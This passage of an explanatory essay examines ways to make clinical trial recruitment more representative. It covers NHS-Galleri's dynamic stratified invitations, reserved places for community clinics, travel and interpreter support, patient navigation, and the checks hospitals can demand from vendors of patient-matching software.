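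*Dynamic data-enabled stratified sampling for trial invitations with application in NHS-Galleri* describes an alternative to purely random invitation. Researchers reviewed enrolment each week, and a program then decided which groups to invite next and drew random samples within groups defined by age, sex and general practice. The program also used a model to predict who would enrol, and sent more invitations where the expected response was low, whereas a recruiter seeking speed would send fewer there.

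Response was much lower in the most deprived fifth of areas, where the trial sent 21.5 invitations per participant, than in the least deprived fifth, where it sent 4.6. Even so, 42% of participants came from the two most deprived fifths, compared with 35% of people that age in England and 41% in the regions where the trial recruited. If the trial had invited people in proportion to those regions' populations and response rates had stayed the same, only about 20% of participants would have come from the two most deprived fifths, but the trial would have needed about 7.6 invitations per participant instead of 10.6. These estimates probably exaggerate the program's effect, because the researchers classified invitees by their surgery's postcode and participants by their own.

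Results for ethnicity were worse. Black people made up 1.4% of participants but 2.8% of the English population aged 50 and over, and Asian people made up 3.3% of participants but 5.3% of that population. The central lists didn't record individuals' ethnicity, so the program had to rely on the ethnic mix around each surgery, which it did only from week 35. Sending more invitations didn't always solve the problem. In South East London, where Black people are 18.5% of the population, they received an estimated 25% of invitations but made up only 8.9% of those who enrolled.

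A screening trial can send another 100,000 letters, but a trial for a rare disease may run out of eligible patients in group B, and then reordering the list won't help.

### Keeping places open for slower outreach

Many trials let sites compete to enrol patients until the trial is full. Under the protocol in *Endovascular vs conservative treatment in patients with chronic subdural hematomas*, for example, all centres recruit competitively, and large centres are expected to enrol three to five patients a month and the others one or two.

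Suppose a trial has 120 places. A large hospital enrols 20 people a month from the start, while a group of community clinics needs three months to prepare and then enrols five a month. The trial fills in under five and a half months, with 12 people from the clinics. Reserving 36 places for the clinics would guarantee them those places but extend recruitment to more than ten months. If the sponsor opened any unfilled reserved places to all sites after month eight, the trial would fill within another two weeks, with about 27 people from the clinics.

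Preparing the clinics before the trial opens works better than either. If both routes started together, the trial would fill in just under five months, with 24 people from the clinics and no reserved places.

Reserving trial places by site or type of outreach is less open to legal challenge than reserving them by race. But it is easier to game, because clinics could fill their places with the patients who are easiest to enrol.

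### Making it easier to take part

Group B's enrolment rate of 15% may reflect practical obstacles. If transport or interpreters raised it to 25%, staff could enrol 113 people from the same 400 approaches with group B making up 30% of participants, compared with 92 without the support. Enrolling those 21 extra people without the support would take about 90 more approaches, so the support is worth buying if it costs less than those approaches. With the support, even approaching people in random order would enrol 114, 26% of them from group B. Removing a barrier can therefore slow a trial much less than reordering its list.

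The example assumes a large effect, and studies of practical support haven't shown that such an effect is typical. Costs do put some people off. In *Understanding the financial cost of cancer clinical trial participation*, more than one in ten respondents had declined a cancer trial because of cost, though all the respondents were already receiving financial assistance and probably had lower incomes than most patients. *Financial reimbursement for clinical trial participation costs* describes a pilot in the US Deep South that paid women with breast cancer without asking for receipts. All of them stayed in their trials, but the pilot couldn't show whether payment changes who joins.

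Hospitals also employ navigators, who help patients find a trial and deal with obstacles such as travel. *Connecting Patients with Clinical Trials Using Patient Navigation*, a 2026 review, found one randomised trial with enrolment as its main outcome, and navigation made no difference. Three of five observational comparisons found an improvement. In another programme, which had no comparison group, Black patients' share of enrolment rose from 3% to 7%. There is even less evidence for coaching. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* includes a single study of coaches for minority patients, in which 16 people with a coach and 13 without one joined a trial, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

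The TOTAL project, run by Stanford and Morehouse School of Medicine, may provide a more informative test. It randomised 37 US trial sites to a community ambassador, patient registries, social media advertising or their usual methods. *Diverse Recruitment for Clinical Trials Using Three Diversity-Enhancing Interventions* (Cruz, Yuthok and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with site staff, not enrolment by group. One team credited its ambassador with bringing in more Asian American participants, through a local cardiologist, but saw little change among Hispanic and African American patients. Other teams saw no change in diversity. Staff also complained about transport, missing translations and strict eligibility criteria, which an ambassador can't fix.

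Bringing the trial closer to patients reduces how far they have to travel. NHS-Galleri took blood in 11 mobile clinics at 151 locations, many of them supermarket and leisure-centre car parks, and offered interpreters. Interpreting, step-free access and hearing support helped at 6.1% of appointments. Swanton and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the clinics from that of the invitations. Distance matters more for rural patients. *The intersection of travel burdens and financial hardship in cancer care* cites a US study in which urban lung cancer patients were about four times as likely as rural ones to be treated somewhere with a suitable trial. Paying for travel to a patient's usual hospital does little if that hospital has no suitable trial.

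If support raised B's rate only from 15% to 18%, the hospital would enrol 100 people at the 30% mix, still eight more than without support. But a sponsor would have to consider more carefully whether the gain justified the price.

### Counting people at every step

A sponsor that knows only the final mix of enrolled patients can't tell which remedy to use. Suppose a matcher finds 90% of eligible patients in group A but only 60% in group B. B's share then falls from 30% of eligible patients to 22% of those flagged. Staff approach flagged patients in random order, but those in B enrol less often, so B makes up about 12.5% of those who enrol. The matcher accounts for roughly eight percentage points of the drop, and lower enrolment after the approach for roughly ten. Interpreters might raise enrolment among the B patients who are approached, but they wouldn't help the matcher find the ones it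 misses.

The counts are only useful if someone has to act on them. A hospital could agree to stop using the ranking whenever B falls below 20% of the people approached. But with 40 approaches a month, random selection would break that rule about one month in 18, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten months would be over 40%. Applying the rule to the running total prevents most false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. The counts will also understate B's share if staff record ethnicity less often for patients in that group.

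Stopping recruitment altogether would harm the trial, so the rule should stop the software instead. Wójcik and colleagues propose something similar in their framework for trial sites. A new tool first runs alongside the existing process and is tested against thresholds that the site and sponsor set beforehand. If it later breaches them, it returns to that stage. The triggers they name include declining performance, security incidents and unchecked changes to the model. They don't name a gap between groups, but a site could add a limit on such gaps to its thresholds. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

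### What a hospital can require of a vendor

A hospital has the most influence before it signs the contract. It should ask the vendor for sensitivity in each group, measured on the hospital's own patients. If sensitivity is around 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 eligible patients from each group. Few hospitals will have that many eligible patients from a small group for a single trial, so vendors would need to pool results across sites. The contract should also require vendors to report the match rate for each group. Otherwise a vendor could reach 100% sensitivity in group B by flagging everyone in it, and staff would have to find out who was ineligible.

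The hospital should also require a log of the patients nobody contacted and why, whether the software ranked them too low, a fact was missing from the record, or staff ran out of time. For someone like Ruth, the entry might read "no ejection fraction found", and a coordinator could go and look for the letter. A European hospital could also use the log to see which patients no human had reviewed, which matters because the GDPR restricts some fully automated decisions. According to Wójcik and colleagues, the EU's highest court has held that an automated score can itself count as the decision if people rely on it heavily. The log would also create a new store of sensitive data about people who never asked to be considered, so the hospital would have to limit who can read it and for how long.

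A vendor could also rerun the same records with irrelevant details changed, as Ji and colleagues did with race and income, and rerun each record unchanged to measure random variation. The hospital should repeat these tests whenever the vendor updates the model, so the contract has to require notice of updates and let the hospital suspend the software.

Large academic hospitals may be able to run these checks themselves. Wójcik and colleagues expect small community sites to depend on sponsors for test results, training and support, and warn that most trial budgets don't cover the work. If a sponsor wants more patients from those sites, it will probably have to pay for the checks as well as the interpreters.
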